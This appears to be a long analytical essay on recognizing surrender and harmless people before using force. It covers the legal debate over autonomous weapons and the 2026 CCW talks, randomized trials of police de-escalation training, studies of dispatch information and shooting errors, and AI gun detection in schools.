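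A weapon on a *long leash* might be an underwater vehicle that hunts all military shipping across a wide area for months. The person who launches it has little idea which ships will have surrendered by the time it finds them. One response is to estimate the risk of attacking a ship that has surrendered, and to launch if that risk is low enough. The risk is the chance that a target has surrendered by the time the weapon arrives, multiplied by the chance that the weapon fails to recognize the surrender. If the weapon fails to recognize one surrender in ten, and one target in 1,000 has surrendered when it arrives, it will wrongly attack one target in 10,000. If it roams for longer and one target in 50 has surrendered, it will wrongly attack one in 500.

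Under either assumption, a soldier who surrenders has the same one-in-ten chance that the weapon will attack him. This helps explain Sparrow's doubt that the calculation is enough. If the duty to take precautions is owed to that particular soldier, showing that few people are in his position may not satisfy it. Sparrow also asks whether launching such a weapon breaches the ban on denying quarter. The commander may sincerely wish the weapon were better at recognizing surrender, but knows that some people who try to surrender will have no chance. The answer depends on whether armies must safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only refrain from deliberately denying it.

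Both sides can cite land mines as a precedent. The Ottawa Convention bans mines aimed at people, but the law allows anti-tank mines, which cannot recognize surrender either. Sparrow ends undecided about weapons that could strike long after launch. He writes that a sufficiently low risk of attacking a target that has surrendered might be acceptable, but that it still seems wrong to launch something that could strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

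### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) goes further, proposing that states ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the pattern its software searches for, represents people. The ICRC (2022) had already called for ruling out such weapons, partly to protect people who are hors de combat.

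The ICRC gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not seriously endanger people the law protects, including the wounded, the sick and those who are surrendering. Police and other security forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. Software that recognized surrender better would weaken only the first reason. Sparrow accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in principle do whatever a person can.

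Armies could still aim autonomous weapons at objects, but the ICRC wants to limit the targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops but stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians, which could happen just before the weapon strikes. Tanks and warships have crews, however, and a weapon that recognized only the shape of a tank could kill crew members who had opened the hatches and climbed out. The ban would therefore leave part of the surrender problem unsolved, though Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly handle that part.

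### Must a machine read minds?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that to recognize surrender, a machine has to recognize conduct, such as raised hands or a white flag, rather than intentions. He considers this much like recognizing a uniform. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so a soldier who wants to surrender but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. If he raises his hands, he is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick, until he does something hostile such as picking up his weapon.

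This is a good answer to the claim about minds, but a weaker one to the claim that signals vary. Heller refers to a limited number of internationally recognized behaviors, but the passage he quotes from the official commentary begins with "In general", which suggests that the list is not complete. Suppose a man with a broken arm raises the other one and shouts in his own language. An infantryman would probably understand him, but a weapon that recognized only the standard gestures might shoot him. Article 41 protects a person if the attacker should have recognized the surrender in the circumstances.

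Heller's larger argument is that critics compare machines with an unrealistic soldier, one who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Psychologists have found over several decades that bias, negative emotions and physical limits badly distort people's decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. Some critics object that machines feel no compassion, but Heller replies that the law of war does not require it and that its benefits in combat are much smaller than the harm done by stress and anger. People are also not obviously better than machines at detecting feigned surrender, since armies would have abandoned the trick long ago if it never worked.

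A machine also has no instinct for self-preservation, so Heller expects it to wait longer than a soldier would and gather more information before firing. With the invented losses used earlier, the threshold formula required 90 percent certainty before shooting. If holding fire endangers only a machine, and the loss from a miss therefore falls from 1,000 units to 100, the threshold rises to about 99 percent. The benefit shrinks if the machine is protecting soldiers. Someone also has to program it to wait, and an army short of drones may prefer to shoot sooner.

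This evidence about human weakness matters mainly for the empirical standard. If frightened soldiers often shoot people who are surrendering, a machine can match them more easily, but it is no closer to matching a soldier who does his duty. Heller says that even most critics who judge by consequences accept compliance "as well as human soldiers" as the test, and he cites Sparrow in support. But in the sentence he quotes, Sparrow is explaining the reasonable expectation standard, which soldiers do not always meet.

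Heller concedes that autonomous weapons lacked common sense when he wrote. He also concedes that judging whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting can be harder for a machine than recognizing surrender, because it sometimes depends on the civilian's intentions. He is most persuaded by an objection unrelated to recognition, that democracies may go to war more readily if machines reduce casualties. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

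### What an attacker can be expected to know

An unconscious soldier gives no signal, so the argument from clear signals does not cover him. For this case, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, applies a rule from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders and soldiers by the information reasonably available to them when they acted. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the people in front of him. A pilot flying over it at high speed can do neither, so the law expects less of him. Wood argues that what a machine has to recognize likewise depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. Poor sensors limit the missions on which an army may use the weapon, but they do not make the weapon itself unlawful.

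The comparison with the pilot is not quite fair, because an army chooses what sensors to put in a drone. If being unable to detect surrender were a complete excuse, a manufacturer could create that excuse by leaving out a camera. Wood says in a note that a system's limitations do not excuse anyone from complying with the law, and that commanders must consider those limitations when deciding where to use the system. But he also thinks that highly limited systems may be permissible in critical missions, after weighing military need against expected harm. The proportionality rule he quotes covers harm to civilians and does not mention soldiers who have surrendered, so it gives a commander little help in deciding how many expected mistaken killings of those soldiers are acceptable.

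Wood accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Autonomous weapons must therefore have at least some means of recognizing people who are out of the fight, or commanders must use them in ways that avoid the problem, for example in single strikes, with no second attack that could kill people wounded by the first. The second option is much like Sparrow's tight leash. In wars where fighters wear no uniform, Wood thinks a machine should often hold its fire until someone acts violently, as human soldiers should. This is close to Canning's proposal to attack only troops who are firing.

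Wood's main example shows both the appeal of autonomous weapons and the difficulty surrender poses for them. An enemy command center in a city contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognizes combat dress would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood argues that the law requires an attacker who has both weapons to use the drone, unless there is a military reason to save it for another mission.

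The drone is clearly better for the civilians. But because it flies from room to room, it also gives soldiers time to surrender, which the bomb does not. After the first shots, some of the soldiers farther down the corridor may drop their weapons and raise their hands. Wood nevertheless expects his drone to kill every soldier in the building, which is hard to reconcile with the minimum he accepts elsewhere. A more selective weapon can create chances to surrender, and it then has to recognize the people who take them.

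The two sides also disagree about when an attack takes place. Wood holds that a weapon cannot attack anyone, because it only executes a process that a person has started. Sparrow had already pointed out a consequence of this view in 2015. If launching the weapon is the attack, it is most naturally an attack on everyone the weapon might strike, and the larger that group, the more likely it includes someone who has surrendered. Treating each strike as a separate attack by the machine avoids this result but leaves unclear who is responsible for the strike. The difference hardly matters for a weapon that flies for a minute, but for one that roams for weeks, it determines whether a strike is legally judged by what the commander knew at launch or by what the weapon's camera recorded at the time of the strike.

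### When a stronger attacker must spare more people

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) claim that whether a soldier is hors de combat, or out of the fight, depends on what each side can do to the other. Their argument would make the law much more demanding for machines. They imagine a column of tanks that meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot damage a tank, and no apparent means of calling for help. None has surrendered or been wounded. Umbrello and Wood argue that the Iraqis are nevertheless hors de combat because they are powerless, and that the tank crews may not attack them unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

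If friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis are even more outmatched, but they are still in the fight because they can now kill someone. By the same argument, soldiers facing an armored robot that they cannot damage may be in its power and entitled to protection, while the same soldiers facing a flimsy drone may not be. Each type of autonomous weapon would therefore need its own standard. Umbrello and Wood say they are not claiming that current or near-future systems can make such distinctions, only that the law requires them to.

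Few armies would accept this reading, since the law generally lets soldiers attack enemies who are not threatening anyone at the time. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct reply to one obvious counterexample: everyone agrees that a train carrying troops far behind the front is a lawful target. Wood has since moved away from the argument, writing in a note to the 2026 article that no enemy is truly defenseless unless he is incapacitated or in custody, because even an unarmed person can kill.

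### What machines can do now

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that recognizing objects in real time, from a moving machine in natural light, was beyond even the most sophisticated computer vision. This is no longer true. In 2023 Heller cited a commercial system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about the same as people. Programs have also become better at following the order of events, as Han and colleagues showed with their video system. Neither result comes from a battlefield, where smoke, distance and mud may hide a person's hands or weapon.

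Evidence about surrender itself is much thinner. Heller writes that existing weapons can recognize raised hands, citing an earlier article by Wood. In a 2026 article, Wood says that manufacturers have already built such recognition into some systems, and gives South Korean sentry guns as the example. According to a note, which cites two reports from 2015, these guns "are claimed" to demand surrender aloud and recognize several signs of it. These passages suggest that engineers have worked on the problem, but none gives the rate at which a gun would shoot someone with his hands up. Without that figure, nobody can say which of Sparrow's three standards the guns meet.

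Injury is harder to recognize than a raised hand because an incapacitated soldier may lie as still as one who is hiding. Wood expects progress in optics and image recognition to help. He also suggests limiting a weapon to attacking people who are clearly not incapacitated. Such a weapon would not need to diagnose wounds, but it would have to spare many motionless enemies.

Some inventors would change the signal instead of the weapon. Human Flag's *HF SIGNAL 01*, a present-day successor to Sparrow's surrender beacon, is a proposed standard that combines visual, thermal, audio and digital cues. An autonomous weapon would have to pause when it detected and verified them. The group's founder, Giovanni Nardacci, argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026) that such safeguards may be a way to comply with existing law and not just a policy choice by companies. Human Flag is campaigning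 for its own standard, and its website attributes a sentence about defenseless people to Article 41, which does not contain it. Human Flag has also taken the idea to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where the UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a working paper from the group.

A related proposal, *A next-generation protective emblem*, would give people who are not fighting an emblem that machines could detect at several frequencies. It considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. These may work well for a hospital, which can register in advance, but a soldier who decides to surrender during a battle may have no registered device. A weapon that required one would reject even a clear surrender.

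It is also not always clear when armies are using weapons autonomously. Heller reported in 2023 that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones could attack without human intervention, but people normally supervised their missions, so it was uncertain whether either had ever struck a target entirely on its own.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that makes decisions by consensus. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to agree on the elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Support for going further grew during the talks. In September 2025, Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025)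 reported a joint statement by 42 states. By August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) characterized a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It mentioned neither surrender nor hors de combat. The July 2026 draft required tests in realistic and varied conditions and prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions, but objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

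The experts adopted their final text by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized it at a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterizes the weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, requires human judgment and control, and covers responsibility and ways to reduce risk. His summary did not mention surrender. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the agreement but saw no convincing case for new prohibitions.

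Because the text affirms existing law, Article 41 continues to protect people who surrender to an autonomous weapon, at least in wars between states that have ratified the Protocol. But a general affirmation doesn't specify how often the weapon must recognize surrender or what a test of this should include. The experts could set these requirements in a later instrument without accepting the ICRC's ban.

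In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding agreement, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. JURIST reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, so there was no consensus for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots criticized the delay in prohibiting autonomous weapons aimed at people.

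## The case for slowing down, and the evidence from policing

An autonomous weapon may have a second or two to work out whether a man is surrendering. Many police trainers would ask why it has so little time, because they think the best response to an ambiguous threat is usually to gain time and information before judging it. Officers often create the hurry themselves by standing close to a suspect in the open with a gun already aimed. The remedy is de-escalation, which means using time, distance, cover and talk to reduce the need for force. An officer who cannot tell whether a man is giving up can often wait until it is easier to tell.

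### What distance, cover and talk change

The best-known American course of this kind is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an organization of police leaders, developed in 2016. It deals with people who are behaving erratically, for example because of mental illness or drugs, and who have either no weapon or a weapon other than a gun. At its center is a decision model with five steps:

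1. Collect information.
2. Assess the situation, the threats and the risks.
3. Consider police powers and the department's policy.
4. Identify the options and choose the best one.
5. Act, review the result and assess the situation again.

The last step leads back to the first, so officers regularly have a chance to notice that a threat has ended. Suppose a man is shouting on a sidewalk with a kitchen knife at his side. Before they approach, the officers take what ICAT calls a tactical pause. They ask the dispatcher exactly what the caller saw and agree on who will talk. Then they stop behind a parked car 12 meters away. One officer speaks to the man while the others watch his hands.

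A man with a knife running at 5 meters a second covers 3 meters in 0.6 seconds, about the time an officer needs to raise a lowered pistol and fire. At that range the officer has to treat almost any sudden movement as an attack. From 12 meters the man needs 2.4 seconds, which leaves the officer nearly two seconds to see whether he is charging or bending down to put the knife on the ground. ICAT calls this margin the reactionary gap. A car between them widens it, because the man would have to run around the car. But a phone is harder to tell from a pistol at 12 meters than at 3.

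The man's behavior is easier to interpret when only one officer speaks. If three officers shout "Drop it!", "Don't move!" and "Get on the ground!", he cannot obey them all, and they learn little about his intentions if he stands still. If one officer asks him to put down the knife and he does, he is fairly clearly cooperating. If he doesn't, he may be hostile, deaf or too confused to follow, and the officer has time to try something else. Time can remove the danger as well as reveal it, since a frightened man may calm down in ten minutes but not in two seconds.

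### The Louisville trial

For years police departments taught de-escalation without knowing whether it worked. A 2020 survey of the research found 64 evaluations of such training, most from nursing and psychiatry and none from policing, according to *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026), a review for the Niskanen Center, a policy institute.

The first strong test took place in Louisville, Kentucky, where the police department trained 1,049 officers in ICAT during 2019, over two eight-hour days each. Researchers studied the results with a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which everyone eventually receives the training, in random order. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programs, the researchers sorted the nine patrol divisions into three groups with similar numbers of officers and similar rates of crime and arrest, then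 randomly chose the order in which the groups would train. The first group trained from February to May, the second from May to August and the third from September to November.

So by the summer, the first group had finished the course and the third had not begun. Suppose use-of-force incidents fell from 20 a month to 13 in the trained divisions, and from 20 to 18 in the untrained ones. The decline in the untrained divisions might reflect the weather or the news, which affect the whole city. An evaluator would therefore credit the course only with the difference between 18 and 13, a reduction of about 28 percent.

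Those monthly counts are invented, but 28 percent is the actual reduction in the number of people on whom officers used force, leaving out simple control holds that caused no injury. In 2018 there were 458 such people, so a 28 percent reduction would mean nearly 130 fewer a year. Injuries to citizens fell by 26 percent and injuries to officers by 36 percent. PERF, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, took no part in the research.

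The random draw is less powerful than in a drug trial with thousands of patients. Three groups can train in only six orders, so one unusual division could distort the result. That made a second trial especially valuable.

### A shorter course in Indianapolis

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues repeated the experiment in Indianapolis (*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, 2025). Between May 2022 and May 2023, the city's police department trained 1,563 officers, including those who patrolled its six districts. Because it was short of staff, the department cut the course to eight hours and dropped the practice scenarios. It had already added de-escalation to other courses, and its use-of-force reports now include a question about which de-escalation tactics officers used.

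Surveys immediately after the course showed improved attitudes toward the public, people in crisis and the use of force, but four months later only attitudes toward people in crisis were still better than before the course. Officers had become less confident than they were before the course that they could talk suspects down. The share who found the course useful dropped from 69 to 54 percent. About half said they had seldom or never used the tactical pause or the decision model in the previous 60 days, and a fifth said they did not remember the model. Only 34 percent of the patrol officers answered this last survey, so these figures are rough.

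The results for force were better. In the first year or so after training, the number of people on whom officers used force fell by 19.6 percent, and the number who were injured fell by 25.2 percent. Over a longer follow-up, to the end of 2024, the reductions were 18.3 and 21.8 percent. Injuries to officers did not change significantly.

Arrests also fell, by 15.3 percent, which makes the effect of the course harder to isolate. About one arrest in ten in Indianapolis involves force, so fewer arrests would mean less force even if the officers had learned nothing. Relative to arrests, force fell by only about 5 percent, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Engel and colleagues therefore estimate that the training reduced force by between 5 and 19.6 percent. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the course had nothing to do with the drop in arrests, although officers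 who talk for longer may well arrest fewer people. The range for injuries to subjects is 11.5 to 25.2 percent. The long-term figures also depend more on comparisons with the past, because no untrained district remained after May 2023.

Oddly, force stayed down while most of the attitudes faded. The department's policies, supervisors and report forms may have helped keep it down. Focus groups of 20 officers and supervisors, held about 18 months after the training ended, suggest another possibility. Participants said that most time pressure was self-imposed. They said newer officers rushed to avoid looking inefficient, and sometimes used force because they wanted to "get the call over with." If that is typical, a department can reduce force by making it acceptable to take longer, whatever its officers think of the decision model.

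### What the trials did not measure

Both trials counted force of all kinds, but neither recorded how often officers noticed a surrender or mistook a harmless person for a dangerous one. Force could have fallen because officers judged people better, because people complied sooner, or because officers avoided confrontations. The main Indianapolis analysis also left out cases in which officers only pointed a gun, because the records were inconsistent. A shorter analysis that included them gave similar results. Since ICAT is not designed for encounters with people who have firearms, the trials provide little evidence about an armed robber who lowers his pistol.

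Engel and Cherkauskas found eight studies, covering six courses, that measured officers' behavior in the field with a reasonably strong design.

| Police department | Course | Force | Injuries to subjects | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, shortened | −20% | −25% | No effect found |
| Camden County, New Jersey | ICAT | −40% | Not measured | Not measured |
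| Chicago | Situational Decision-making | −23% | Not measured | −48% |
| Tempe, Arizona | PATROL | No effect found | −58% | No effect found |
| Cincinnati | A local course based on ICAT | No effect found | No effect found | No effect found |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | No effect found | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics, and Trust | No effect found | Not measured | Not measured |

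Some of the successes are weaker than they look. The Camden figure comes from comparing the department with others in New Jersey, and an analysis of individual Camden officers found no significant effect on serious force. Chicago's figure for officers counts days off for any on-duty injury. Cincinnati's course borrowed from ICAT but had no measurable effect, so nobody yet knows which parts of the training matter. Engel helped run three of these studies and write the review, but she and her colleagues reported the failure in Cincinnati along with the successes. In England, a stepped-wedge trial of a redesigned national safety course found less use of force and no added risk to officers, according to *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*.

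The Chicago course comes closest to teaching officers to recognize a false alarm. It trains them to go beyond their first impression of an ambiguous situation and consider other explanations before they respond. Its graduates also performed better in simulations. It is therefore a better model than ICAT for testing recognition itself, although the field results measure use of force rather than recognition.

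### How a false alarm reaches the officer

In November 2014 a man in Cleveland called 911 about someone in a park who was pointing a pistol at people. He said the gun was probably fake and the person was probably a juvenile. The emergency call center passed on neither remark, so the officers heard only that a male had a gun. They drove across the grass and stopped beside Tamir Rice, who was 12 years old and had a replica that fired plastic pellets. One of them shot him within two seconds of arriving, and he died the next day. The officers gave up distance, cover and time by driving so close, and they might have kept all three if they had known what the caller said.

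The case led Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, to test how much such messages matter. For *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, he put 306 working officers through a firearms simulator. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from his university, gives the results. All the officers heard a call about a possible trespasser, then met a man on a screen who matched the description and quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. Of those who heard nothing more, 28 percent shot him, compared with 62 percent of those who heard an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6 percent of those who heard that he appeared to be talking on a cellphone.

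Context can therefore cause false alarms as well as prevent them. The man made the same movement each time, but the error rate varied tenfold depending on one sentence of context. Officers made many more mistakes with an inaccurate sentence than with none. An accurate sentence prevented most of the mistakes, though the same sentence might have slowed officers down if the caller had mistaken a pistol for a phone.

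*"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021) cites Los Angeles police figures showing that officers wrongly perceived a deadly threat in 30 of 211 shooting incidents from 2013 to 2017. It also describes the death of Alfred Olango in El Cajon, California, in 2016. An officer was pointing a gun at Olango and ordering him to take his hand out of his pocket. Olango pulled out a vaping device and held it in both hands like a pistol, and the officer shot him.

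Taylor suspected that the position of an officer's gun contributed to mistaken shootings. He had 313 officers face a man on a screen 10 feet away, whose hands were in his pockets. All of them had been told that he seemed to have a gun. Taylor randomly assigned each officer to start with the pistol aimed, at chest height or at navel height. Six seconds later, the man drew either a gun or a phone, also chosen at random. When he drew a phone, 64 percent of officers who started with the pistol aimed shot him, compared with 30 percent of those who started at navel height (Wyoming Public Media, 2020). *Study*, an article for police by Remsberg, puts the rate at chest height above 50 percent.

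Every officer who faced a gun still fired from the lower position, but they took an average of 0.62 seconds instead of 0.51. Taylor suggests that raised arms and a raised pistol may block the officer's view of the suspect's hands, and that the extra 0.11 seconds may be long enough to recognize a phone.

Lowering the pistol spares 34 of every 100 men with phones but delays the officer by 0.11 seconds. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the man really has a gun. If he has one half the time, and we count shooting an innocent man as equal to the death of an officer, lowering the pistol is worthwhile unless the delay adds more than 34 percentage points to an officer's chance of dying when the man is armed, which seems very unlikely. If nine men in ten have guns, the break-even point falls to about 4 points and the choice is much closer. Taylor wants more research before any department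 makes the lower position a rule.

### When the danger ends after the shooting starts

Some threats end while an officer is firing. A suspect may drop his gun after the second shot, and the officer may fire three more. The psychologist Bill Lewinski and colleagues at the Force Science Institute, a private company that trains police, have measured how long officers take to stop. Lexipol's *Why So Many Shots Fired?* describes their experiments with 102 experienced officers, who had to stop shooting at a simple signal. Some stopped at once, while the slowest pulled the trigger six more times. An officer who needed 0.56 seconds to react could fire three or four extra rounds. According to Police1, stopping generally takes longer during continuous rapid fire, which is how officers learn to shoot when their lives are in danger.

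Delays in real encounters are probably longer. The officers in the laboratory knew that a signal was coming and what it meant, whereas an officer in the street must first recognize that the man has given up. In court, the findings can explain why a fourth or fifth shot followed a surrender, but they cannot explain why the officer fired the first one or excuse someone who goes on shooting for several seconds.

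The distinction matters because Lewinski's work has often been used to defend officers. Police Magazine, in an admiring profile, credits his experiments with keeping a California officer from being criminally charged after fatally shooting a man in the back, and later with keeping a lawsuit by the man's survivors from going to trial. The New York Times reported in 2015 that an editor of the American Journal of Psychology had called his work pseudoscience. A group that trains officers and helps defend them has an interest in finding that extra shots are unavoidable. The measurements may still be right, but independent laboratories should repeat them before courts rely on them. Taylor was also an instructor for Force Science when he ran the dispatch study, as Police1 noted, though his results were not favorable to the police.

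### How far back a court may look

American courts used to disagree about how much of an encounter to consider when judging a police shooting. Some applied a "moment-of-threat" rule and considered only whether the officer was in danger when he fired. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Felix told him to get out of the car. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later, with his head above the roof and unable to see inside, he fired twice and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled for Felix.

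Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the inquiry into whether force was reasonable "has no time limit." Earlier events may show why an officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or as innocuous. The moment of the shot will still often matter most. The Court did not decide whether Felix had acted lawfully, and sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider.

Considering the events that led up to a shooting can also favor the police. Kagan discussed an earlier case in which a driver fled, sometimes at more than 100 miles an hour, hit a police car and came almost to a stop. His daughter argued that the chase was already over when an officer shot him. The Court had disagreed, because he was still spinning his wheels and trying to reverse, and his driving over the previous five minutes suggested that he would soon endanger people again. Someone who saw only the nearly stopped car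 might have concluded that the threat had ended.

The decision leaves a gap because the justices declined to say whether an officer's role in creating the danger, for example by jumping onto a moving car, counts against him. Advocates of slowing down care most about that question. Another gap is that courts consider only the facts "as then known to the officer." In a case like Tamir Rice's, a caller's doubts about the gun would not count against an officer who never heard them, even if the call center could easily have passed them on.

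### When waiting costs lives

Critics of de-escalation argue that it teaches officers to hesitate, and that hesitation gets people killed. The best laboratory support is *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (2011), by Blair, Pollock and colleagues, in which officers aimed at a suspect who held a gun pointing at the ground. According to Police1, suspects who attacked fired an average of 0.38 seconds after they first moved, and even under ideal conditions an officer could probably fire no sooner than the suspect. Blair and colleagues conclude that if an armed suspect ignores orders to drop his gun, it may be reasonable to shoot him before he raises it.

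But the researchers had told a fifth of the suspects to surrender, and an officer who always fired first would have shot all of them too. Taylor's officers took longer than 0.38 seconds to fire even with their pistols aimed, so officers are at a disadvantage even if they don't lower their pistols. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, but in both the officer faced an armed man and had no cover. An officer behind a wall or an engine block can wait to see what the man does with the gun. Cover is not always available, and Blair and colleagues' argument is much stronger when it isn't.

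Active shooters are a harder objection to slowing down, because police who take cover do not protect the people being shot. In 2022 a gunman at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, killed 19 children and two teachers. Officers were inside the school within minutes, but they wrongly judged that the danger had subsided, and more than an hour passed before they confronted and killed him. The Justice Department concluded in 2024 that they should have recognized an active shooter at once, but had instead treated him as a barricaded suspect, with whom police have time to negotiate.

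Most supporters of slowing down accept this. Their advice applies when little harm is likely during the wait, and ICAT's restriction to people without firearms reflects that. A man alone on a sidewalk with a knife can injure few people in the next five minutes if officers keep others away, while a gunman in a classroom can kill someone every few seconds. Officers have reason to wait in the first case and to act immediately in the second, even if they are equally unsure what each man intends.

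The evidence on officers' own safety is fairly reassuring. Of the five studies in the Niskanen review that measured injuries to officers, two found a reduction and three found no effect. The Indianapolis result is too imprecise to rule out a small increase. By the usual statistical margin, it is compatible with anything from an 11 percent drop in incidents in which officers were injured to a 19 percent rise.

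### What carries over to machines

Heller expects autonomous weapons to hold their fire longer than soldiers because a machine has no body to protect. Taylor's results suggest that this would remove only some of the mistakes. His officers' errors followed what the dispatcher had told them to expect, so self-protection alone does not explain them. A simulator cannot frighten people as a real gun does, so the experiment probably understates the role of fear. But training data and instructions also build expectations into software, and a drone that receives a target wrongly labeled "armed" could repeat the dispatcher's mistake without feeling any fear.

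The lesson about messages applies most directly to camera systems that alert the police. An alert reporting a gun affects an officer as Taylor's update did, even when the object is a bag of chips, as it was in one school. The alert should therefore include the image, the system's confidence and any doubts expressed by a caller or guard. A correction should follow as soon as someone learns that the object is harmless or that the person has put it down. The National Policing Institute has called for research into technology that would help call takers and dispatchers judge how reliable their information is.

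Machines could be much better than people at ceasing fire. If a gun fires four shots a second, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about seven frames between shots. Fast enough software could check before each shot whether the target had dropped his weapon, and unlike a person, it would not have to interrupt an automatic sequence of trigger pulls. Designers would have to build in that check, though, and keep smoke and recoil from spoiling the camera's view. Even then, the machine could not recall a bullet it had fired, and many missiles cannot turn away once they are close to the target.

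Distance helps some machines more than others. A drone can back away, hover and look from another angle, and its owner may accept the risk of losing it by waiting. A fixed sentry gun cannot move to get a better view, and a fast missile cannot pause while it gathers more information. When other people are in danger, as with an active shooter, a machine has no more time than a police officer would, even if its owner is willing to lose it.

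Talking is the hardest part of de-escalation to transfer to a robot. A robot can give one clear order through a loudspeaker and wait for an answer, which is better than three officers shouting at once. But the officers in these trials were human and could listen, bargain and reassure people. A machine might calm a man in crisis because it cannot lose its temper, or terrify him because he does not believe it will spare him.

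## The case for sounding the alarm first in schools and public places

Even people who want officers to slow down make an exception for active shooters, and schools buy gun detectors for those cases. In September 2024 a shooter killed four people and injured seven others at Apalachee High School in Winder, Georgia. In October 2026 an attacker shot through the locked doors of an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, and killed three children and a teacher. An attacker can do that much harm in a few minutes, so a warning one minute earlier can save lives.

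The argument for sounding the alarm first is that a gunman the software misses may kill people, while someone can dismiss a false alarm, such as an umbrella mistaken for a rifle, by looking at a picture for a few seconds. On this view, the software can flag anything shaped like a gun, regardless of context, and leave a person to work out whether it is a toy, a stage prop or a weapon. Under the invented losses used earlier, any chance of danger above 0.1 percent justified a second look.

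The price is also modest. Baltimore County, Maryland, has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software scans camera footage for guns, according to the local news site The Banner. That is about $5,250 a year for each of the county's 165 schools.

Most people who make this case in public have a stake in it. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) quotes Chuck Efstration, a Georgia legislator whose district includes Apalachee and who sponsored a bill to require weapons detection in every public school. He told a committee that courthouses screen visitors even though people there may be at risk in other ways, and asked, "Why can't we do that for public schools?" Omnilert says its product gives schools more time by spotting a gun before anyone fires it. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said school and police officials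 had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes, but the statement that includes his remark describes none of them.

Weapon detection systems have had some documented successes in schools. One district's system identified six real firearms, according to *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in the security trade press. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old student after a detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack. Few parents would want such guns to go undetected, even though nobody can say what these students would have done with them.

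### From a camera frame to a police car

Camera-based detection works in roughly the same way whichever company sells it. In Baltimore County, the steps are as follows:

1. The software takes frames from the school's existing security cameras and searches them for people and the objects around them.
2. It scores each suspicious object by how strongly it resembles a firearm, and drops those below a set threshold.
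3. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the rest and discard the ones they think are harmless.
4. They send the others to the school district, with an enlarged image, a short video and the location of the camera.
5. The district's safety staff either validate the alert or cancel it.
6. If they validate it, they call the police.

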